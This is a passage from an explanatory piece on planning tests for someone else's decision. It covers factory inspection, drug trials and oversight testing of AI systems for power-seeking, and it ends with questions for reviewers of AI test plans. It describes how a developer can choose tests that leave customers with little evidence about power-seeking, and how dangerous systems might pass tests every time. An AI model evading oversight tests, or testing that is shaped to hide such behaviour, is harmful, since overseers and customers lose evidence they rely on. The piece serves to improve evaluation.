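| At random, uses all 30 inspections | 0.524 |
| Aims at its own best decision, stops when satisfied | 0.648 |

The policy that took account of the customer sent 96% of its first five inspections to the suspected zones. The policy in the last row sent 15% there and often stopped early, and the customer accepted fewer than 1% of the batches. It did worse than random inspection because it collected enough evidence to satisfy the manufacturer but not the customer.

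An AI developer can make the same mistake. At L = 10,000, a developer with a 1% prior for power-seeking needs two clean oversight results before retraining is better than withholding, but a customer with the same losses and a 5% prior needs four. If the customer decides, a developer who stops at two has wasted both runs.

In another experiment, a drug company plans a trial for a regulator who applies a fixed statistical test. A design that adapts halfway through had an expected benefit of about 58 million euros, compared with 52 million for the best design without an interim decision. If the regulator shared the company's beliefs and goals, the best single-stage plan would be to run no trial, but that plan would be worth nothing under the regulator's actual test.

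A developer who plans tests for somebody else's decision can also manipulate that decision. Iqbal and Rainforth show that a decision maker who sees all the data, interprets it correctly and chooses what is best by their own standards can't expect to end up worse off than with no data. But the experimenter can still choose the informative tests that suit its own interests. For example, a developer eager to sell might run twenty grading tests and one oversight test, publish every result honestly, and still leave the customer with little evidence about power-seeking.

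The method also requires a good description of the other party's rule. If several parties may use the results, the experimenter can minimise either the average loss across their rules or the largest loss under any one of them. Minimising the largest loss protects only against the rules the experimenter has listed.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a finished test plan can ask:

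1. For each dangerous hypothesis, which test would give different results if it were true, and how likely is the whole plan to miss it?
2. Who set the losses, did they do it before testing began, and did anyone who would bear the harm have a say?
3. Where does the flag rate for a dangerous system come from? If the true rate were a third as high, how many clean results would the decision need?
4. What share of dangerous systems would have to pass a test every time before more runs became useless? Which other test would catch those systems?
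5. What combination of results ends the testing, and what happens if the budget runs out first?
6. Who investigates a flag, what follow-up tests are ready, and is withholding the system a real option?
7. Does the reported probability use the real prior, with no consequence weights in it?
8. Will the report include every run, including those that the developer considered faulty?
9. Who will act on the results, by what rule, and could any likely result lead them to a worse decision than they would make without the test?
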